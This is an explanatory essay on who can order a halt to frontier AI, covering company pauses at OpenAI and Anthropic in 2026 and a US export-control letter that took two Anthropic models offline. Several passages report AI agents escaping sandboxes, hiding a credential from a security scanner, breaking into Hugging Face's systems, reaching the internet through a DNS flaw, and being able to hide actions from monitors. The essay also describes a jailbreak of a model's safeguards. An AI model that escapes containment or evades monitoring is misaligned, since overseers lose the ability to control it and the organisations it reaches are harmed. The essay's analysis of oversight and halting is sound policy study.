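# Who should be able to order a halt on frontier AI, and on what evidence?

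## What is a prepared halt, and what must be settled before it can be used?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Newer models will soon overtake this year's leading ones, so anyone who orders a halt to frontier AI has to state what counts as frontier on the day of the order.

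A prepared halt is an arrangement for stopping frontier AI development or deployment on order. Governments or companies set it up in advance and keep it on standby. Invoking it means giving the order. It consists of rules, agreements and technical controls that would let someone with recognised authority act quickly if signs of serious danger appeared. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four dangers that might call for a prepared halt: people losing control of AI systems that pursue unintended goals, malicious use (such as for a new biological weapon or a large cyberattack), war between states racing for an advantage, and an extreme concentration of power. No single order would address all of these dangers.

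### What a halt can stop

The narrowest halt takes a model away from its users. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The legal scholar Oren Perez uses this as the opening case in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

Withdrawing a model from the public does not necessarily stop its use inside the company. Developers use models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and a halt on internal use is a separate order. OpenAI ordered a partial halt of this kind in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet tightened security controls, but Perez points out that it continued developing the model.

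Training is the computation that produces a model. Halting a company's training runs prevents its next model but leaves every finished one in service. Barnett and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference (the running of a finished model) and post-training (further work that adapts a model after its main training run). If the dangerous system already exists, a halt on training comes too late, and the authorities have to restrict inference.

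The widest halt covers frontier development across a country or the world. Whether it is needed depends on the source of the danger. A developer acting alone can deal with a dangerous flaw in a single model. But if the worry is that the whole field is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, one company's halt changes little. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that rivals would race ahead of a company that stopped by itself (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). The same problem arises between countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that a purely American pause might be enough for a short time if American companies had a large enough lead, but that China would also have to stop if the lead were small.

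### Why keep an option that few want to use yet?

Barnett and Scher wrote their paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. They expect the present course of AI development to end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, and they want a global moratorium that could last decades. They concede that the political will for one does not exist, so their main request is only that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option an Off Switch. It would give a legitimate authority the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if it judged that necessary. Malo Bourgon of MIRI granted before a Canadian parliamentary committee that the name misleads people, and said that building an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development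 (proceedings published by openparliament.ca).

A person who thinks MIRI far too gloomy can still want the option of a halt. The means of stopping may take years to build, and nobody can improvise them in a crisis. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from April 2026, adds that a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger, is not guaranteed. Much of the monitoring a halt requires would also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models. Someone who rates the danger as low today may also rate it higher on next year's evidence, and that change of mind will be worth little if no one can act on it.

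Some of the people who build these systems agree. Anthropic argued in a post of 4 June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Perez reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public call for an international capacity to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development.

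Anthropic's worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, but critics dispute this premise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research against the idea that such a process would produce an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, the option to halt loses one of its uses but keeps others, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous even if it never improves itself.

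A prepared halt also has drawbacks. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity can stop AI development if it decides to, but this is harder to accept once the specific measures are listed. Those that Barnett and colleagues catalogue include surveillance of AI research, tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers, and possibly limits on sales of powerful consumer computers. They describe the measures together as a significant expansion of international governmental authority, and they accept that some benefits of AI would arrive later. These drawbacks give someone who thinks the danger is near zero a reason to refuse the measures.

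The more serious objection is that whoever can halt frontier AI could abuse that power. A government, for example, could stop its rivals' AI while continuing to develop its own. Barnett and Scher acknowledge the risk of authoritarian use and illegitimate power grabs, and they also worry that hackers or a misaligned AI system might gain access to the controls. They propose that states build the mechanism for a halt early and jointly, under a treaty with the same obligations for every party. They fear that otherwise one state will win the race to advanced AI and then impose a far more one-sided halt on everyone else.

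This answer is somewhat convincing for a global switch that many parties control. It is much less so for a purely American switch, which the paper suggests as a possible first step, because a single government would hold the power. The paper also rates the risk of a bad lock-in (a lasting authoritarian order, for example) as medium under an off switch and halt, the same as under today's light regulation. The value of the option therefore depends on the rules about who may use it and when.

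### Four questions behind the button

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objects to the terms "kill switch" and "stop button" because they describe a device. He argues that stopping is a practice of institutions, and that any arrangement for it has to settle four questions.

- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what harm to others? (He calls this "technical affordances".)
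- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
- What evidence suffices? ("Epistemic triggers".)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop? ("Epistemic standing".)

It is easy to confuse what evidence should trigger a halt with whose knowledge counts. For example, a rule might make a failed safety test trigger a halt without specifying whether an outside laboratory's test counts or only the developer's own.

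His plainest example is the red stop button on an escalator. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

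The button determined what people could stop, and rules and habits determined everything else. Any passer-by was allowed to press it on seeing a person in trouble, without an expert to confirm what he saw. These are about the easiest rules one could hope for, yet they did not get the button pressed. Washington's transit authority long kept quiet about its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The Boston authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign urging riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. One rescue is little evidence that the campaign worked, but it is consistent with Perez's argument.

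These four questions get harder to answer as the machinery gets more complex. An abrupt refinery shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so California's rules let any employee recommend a shutdown but give the power to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. Perez finds that the questions mostly lack answers for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own through software tools. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the cloud operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the danger point has been reached. A capable system may also mislead the people who test it, which puts the evidence in doubt. Perez writes about running systems and treats the pace of development as a separate problem, but halting a training run or imposing a national moratorium raises the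 same four questions.

Perez also tried to measure how often the authority to stop an AI system is missing and how often the technical means are. Two language models from rival companies coded some 1,400 reported AI incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. In 632 of them a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the gap was legal or institutional. Perez acknowledges that the second figure depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. In incidents involving physical harm or agents, the technical means were usually missing instead. The systems a frontier halt would target may therefore lack a working shutdown mechanism as well as anyone with the authority to use it.

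### False alarms and missed alarms

A prepared halt can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a halt, or a warning calling for one, when the danger isn't real, while a missed alarm is when no halt happens despite a real danger.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders a halt | Justified halt: the escalator stops and a trapped rider gets free | False alarm: a prankster stops the escalator and riders fall |
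| Nobody orders a halt | Missed alarm: riders walk past a trapped man | Justified restraint: the escalator runs and nobody needs help |

For AI, a false alarm would cut users off from services they rely on, delay research and perhaps make a company lose its lead. A missed alarm could do irreparable harm. Barnett and Scher write that "humanity loses" if someone presses the off switch too late. How likely a danger must be before a halt does more good than harm depends on how serious each error is compared with the other. Barnett and Scher ask what the right balance between the two would be but don't answer. Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. Leaving Washington's buttons unpublicised discouraged pranks but made a slow rescue more likely.

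The table makes the decision look simpler than it is. After an escalator is stopped, anyone can see whether a rider was in trouble. But a halt on AI that prevents a disaster leaves no disaster to point to, so a justified halt and a false alarm may look the same for years. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, also observes that a more capable system may avoid only the misdeeds that people would catch, so fewer alarming incidents could mean that the danger has become harder to see. The table's rows also don't account well for timing, since a halt can come too late, as it did when the employee at Davis station stopped the escalator.

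### What to decide in advance

Companies and governments can plan their response to an alarm before it sounds, even though nobody can know then whether it will be a true one. To do so, they need to decide the scope, trigger, authority, duration and review of a halt.

The scope of a halt order determines which activities and actors it covers, and what may continue. Barnett and Scher envisage different levels of halt, which vary in length and in the activities they stop, so that an authority worried about the misuse of some systems would not have to shut down an industry. Even under a long moratorium, MIRI would let much AI work continue, such as work on narrow systems for medical problems.

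The trigger is the evidence or event that requires or permits someone to invoke the halt. Choosing a trigger includes deciding whose tests and reports count.

Decision authority is the recognised power to invoke, extend or lift a halt. Recognition matters in practice. In one case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

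A halt can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The US Clean Air Act allows the environmental regulator to issue emergency orders lasting up to sixty days. The Federal Aviation Administration set no end date when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it flew again. A halt with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it, while a conditional halt stays in force until somebody shows that the danger has gone. No one can yet describe what would show that for frontier AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that they do not know all the technical problems developers would have to solve first.

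The rules for review settle who may overturn a halt and on what grounds. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that the injunction had applied only to the first. Rigs still left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies went bankrupt. A review after the fact may therefore cancel an order without undoing its economic damage.

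## Who inside an AI company can call a halt?

The developer of a frontier model is usually the first party able to stop it, because the developer controls the computers that train the model and its staff see test results and alarming behaviour before anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work during 2026, sometimes for weeks. They have published a good deal about what they stopped and why, but much less about who gave the order.

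### What companies have promised

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have reached 54%.

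The raters thought a framework should state how much protection each level of danger requires, and that the company should commit to stopping development or deployment if it can't provide that protection. Most companies instead wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps such as a pause, which doesn't commit them to pausing. The raters also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several companies measured their own risk against that of competitors, so one careless developer could weaken the standard for the rest.

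Of the twelve companies assessed, only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received no credit. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These percentages need some caution. One of the raters, Siméon Campos, helped propose the scheme that the criteria follow, and the raters accept that scoring is subjective and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. A low score is therefore weak evidence about how a company would behave in a crisis. The finding about wording is more reliable, because anyone can check the phrases against the documents.

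Some of those documents have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. "May be reviewed" makes the advisory group's involvement optional, and "overseen" leaves unclear whether the committee can reverse a decision or order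 a stop that management doesn't want. Neither phrase identifies who makes the determinations. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* with a section on who is responsible for managing risk, which may answer these questions.

Who prepares the evidence for these decisions is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

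OpenAI's clearest rule on stopping applies to staff much lower in the company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on duty do not appear to need permission from above. But the rule covers only the activity that set off the alert, and leaves open whether those teams, or anyone else, could stop a whole training programme.

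### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the reasons. During one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model followed the test's published instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and uploaded its work to a public website. On another task it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not detect it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour.

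Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged whatever they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause or how long it lasted. Some employees had been using the model again for several weeks by the time OpenAI told the public.

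The next stops were broader. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that it also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. On 18 August, citing the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capability, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on the tasks it tries.

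The August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, but again named no decision-maker. It wrote that it had wanted to take the time needed to meet its standards and that it needed an approach going beyond its framework, but it did not describe the pause as required by that framework.

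A third pause followed in September. During training, a research model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

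Before restarting, OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, had reported weaknesses from a separate pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

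During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI still listed Astra among the models it was holding back, and said only that "we" had made the decision.

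### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first stop of this kind also came in August. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. After OpenAI disclosed its July break-in, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had escaped another company's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations.

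Anthropic's second stop was a delay to the pretraining of its next model, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it then had. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

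Of the stops the two companies announced during the year, this is the only one presented as purely precautionary. It is also the hardest to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter does accept that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models in November.

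### Who answers for a stop?

A paper of October 2026 proposes a way to judge such arrangements from outside. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that companies lose control of AI by delegating decisions until nobody is in a position to refuse. They would ask every developer who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it continue. To keep the communications department from writing the reply, they require it to contain four things:

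- a named person who owns the decision (a committee, a job title or a department doesn't count)
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the company has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that it has done neither

An answer that lacks any of the four counts as no answer. The paper opposes having companies compete on the number of stops, since frequent stops may indicate either vigilance or poor control earlier on. It gives the most weight to how many decisions changed after someone objected.

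OpenAI is the natural company to test against these requirements because it has used its power to stop several times, which it says greatly set back its research. It does best on the fourth requirement, since few companies could offer better proof that the power exists. It can also give dates for the start and end of its September pause, and for the extra monitoring of Astra, which it has required since 7 August.

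OpenAI has published how long its September pause lasted and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. But in its accounts of the July and August pauses, it does not report how many people objected to a training run or a release, or how often an objection changed the outcome. Outsiders could not easily check the figures it does give.

OpenAI does worst on the requirement for a named owner. Neither of those accounts identifies the person who ordered the pause or the person who approved the restart. OpenAI has named an advisory group, a board committee and the teams on call, which is the sort of answer the authors rule out. By their standard, OpenAI has not yet said who can order a pause, although someone there plainly did.

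The standard may be too strict, because putting a name on a decision can turn one employee into a scapegoat for a whole company's failure. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a review should judge the decision on what its owner knew at the time. The owner could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but would have no such defense for ignoring a warning without a written reason. They concede that the theory they draw on does not show that their measures will work. A company could pass the test and still stop too late, but outsiders would have someone to question afterwards, which they did not have after the stops of July and August.

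### The case for company authority

A company can act within minutes, faster than any ministry or court could. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the research model within 15 minutes when it reached the internet in September. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI also replayed the July break-in with its new monitoring switched on. The alert came about half an hour after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test, since OpenAI already knew what had happened.

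Companies also have the evidence. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's habits only because employees were using it for real work under supervision. An outside tester with the standard evaluations would probably have missed them. Because a company knows its own systems, it can also be fairly precise about what it stops. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time and decided which could safely resume. An outsider could hardly do that without the company's help.

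But a company can have the evidence without understanding it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". For those two months the company had the information and the power to stop. Its new alerts should shorten such delays for behaviour the monitors can detect, but they offer less protection against patterns nobody has thought to look for.

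### The case against it

Anthropic's June warning about rivals racing ahead applies to any company that orders its own halt. Amodei added in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

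The halts of 2026 show that competition does not prevent companies from stopping, though it may well limit how much they stop and for how long. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and both companies kept selling their existing models throughout. Competition could explain these limits, but so could problems that were fixable in that time, and the published record doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right. It also omits proposed halts that were rejected.

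Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that spending is committed for years ahead, so during a long halt the company would be paying for computers it could not fully use. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made the news, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Their reaction to a six-month halt would be better evidence of how much delay they would accept.

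Even with more money or goodwill, the company would still be judging its own work. OpenAI decided what had gone wrong in September, chose the tests for its repairs and concluded that the repairs were good enough to restart. Anthropic will do the same in January. The people making these judgements may be sincere. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't reliably tell in advance which it will do.

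Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators with the access of an employee, an idea Amodei compared to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison overstates the evaluators' power. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator with an employee's access has none of these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract under which someone outside the company could block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. As far as they can tell, no laboratory has yet described an outsider with the power to stop anything.

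The companies' leaders have begun to accept part of this argument. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability, but they left open who would enforce this. Amodei went further and asked for regulators with the power to block internal training as well as commercial releases. Under his proposal, Anthropic would no longer have the final say over its next model.

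## What happened when the US government had two models withdrawn?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models under pressure from the US government, which had used export-control law. That law governs what American companies may send abroad.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier, on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on safeguards that kept users from its dangerous abilities.

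Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

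Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### What Anthropic received

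The document was a letter to Amodei from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, though early reports called it an order, a directive or export controls, and some said the White House had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter's text supports this reading, and the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later discussed it in those terms before Congress.

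Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign destination or any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Strictly speaking, he did not order the company to withdraw anything. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", with civil and criminal penalties for ignoring it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The 90-minute deadline came from the earlier phone call.

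Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government apparently wanted this. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

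### Did export law reach a hosted model?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) called the framework "facially plausible". Export law has long covered intangible technology as well as goods. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so a trade rule could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The bureau had already used is-informed letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Since the rules define technology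 as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, a model's answers about how to carry out a cyberattack might qualify as technology.

Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so users receive replies but never the model's weights, the numbers that make up the working model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this exchange a release of technology. The government could answer that access gives away the technology gradually, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of Claude's replies, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as a controlled release.

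The bureau's past position is also against it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

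Most of these objections concern the letter's scope. A control on the weights alone would have had a sounder legal basis but would not have affected ordinary users. A control on users in hostile countries would have changed little, because Anthropic was already keeping them out. Only the broad, legally doubtful control could take the models offline.

### The dispute over evidence

The government disclosed very little. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction, and Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He claimed that the jailbreak could lead to a working cyberweapon and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

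Anthropic replied that the bypass unlocked only one borderline behaviour, which is used in routine defensive work, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak that opened up a wide range of attacks. It also argued that other models had comparable capability. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

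Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake in the results of those tests, so the results need outside support, and they have some. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 security leaders signed a letter calling the shutdown reckless.

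The government says it did its own testing. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, so any test of the bypass in that time must have been quick.

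The available evidence of CAISI's view doesn't settle the matter. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. The repaired version blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

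The bypass may not have been the only reason for the letter. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had earlier given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Fear of a leak to China would fit the military-intelligence provision much better than a jailbreak does. It would also explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. If so, Anthropic's comparison with other models would address only part of the government's concern.

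The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic may also have motivated the restriction. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June restriction. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level, which would be a legitimate reason for singling Anthropic out. Without a written reason, outsiders have no good way to tell whether that was the real reason.

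### The case for stopping first

The best defence of the order holds even if the government was wrong about the bypass. Loveless sets it out from an export lawyer's point of view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Officials could later lift the suspension, but nobody could take back a capability that had spread.

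Officials also had more reason to worry than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Anthropic itself had repeatedly said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. The government therefore only had to doubt the safeguards, and it had a demonstration from a company whose investment could lose value because of the warning.

How convincing this is depends on which of two standards applies, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. An incremental-risk standard restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do. A capability-based standard restricts any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. Hoefer takes the second more seriously than its critics do, because waiting for proof that a danger is new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model would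 fall under it, and in June the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

The two sides were also assessing different things. Anthropic tested what the bypass had extracted from Fable 5, which was unremarkable. Officials were worried about what the safeguards were still blocking. A minor bypass could be a sign that a more serious one would follow, or that the safeguards worked where it mattered. More testing might have shown which, and the order allowed time for it.

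During that time, defenders lacked a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, as did allied governments that had begun to rely on it. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier Mythos model. He is inclined to believe officials who were briefed on the threat, and he grants that an export control can gain some time. He still thinks the shutdown made nobody safer, because similar capabilities were already spreading. If he is right, the government delayed defenders more than attackers.

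### Who decided, and what ended it?

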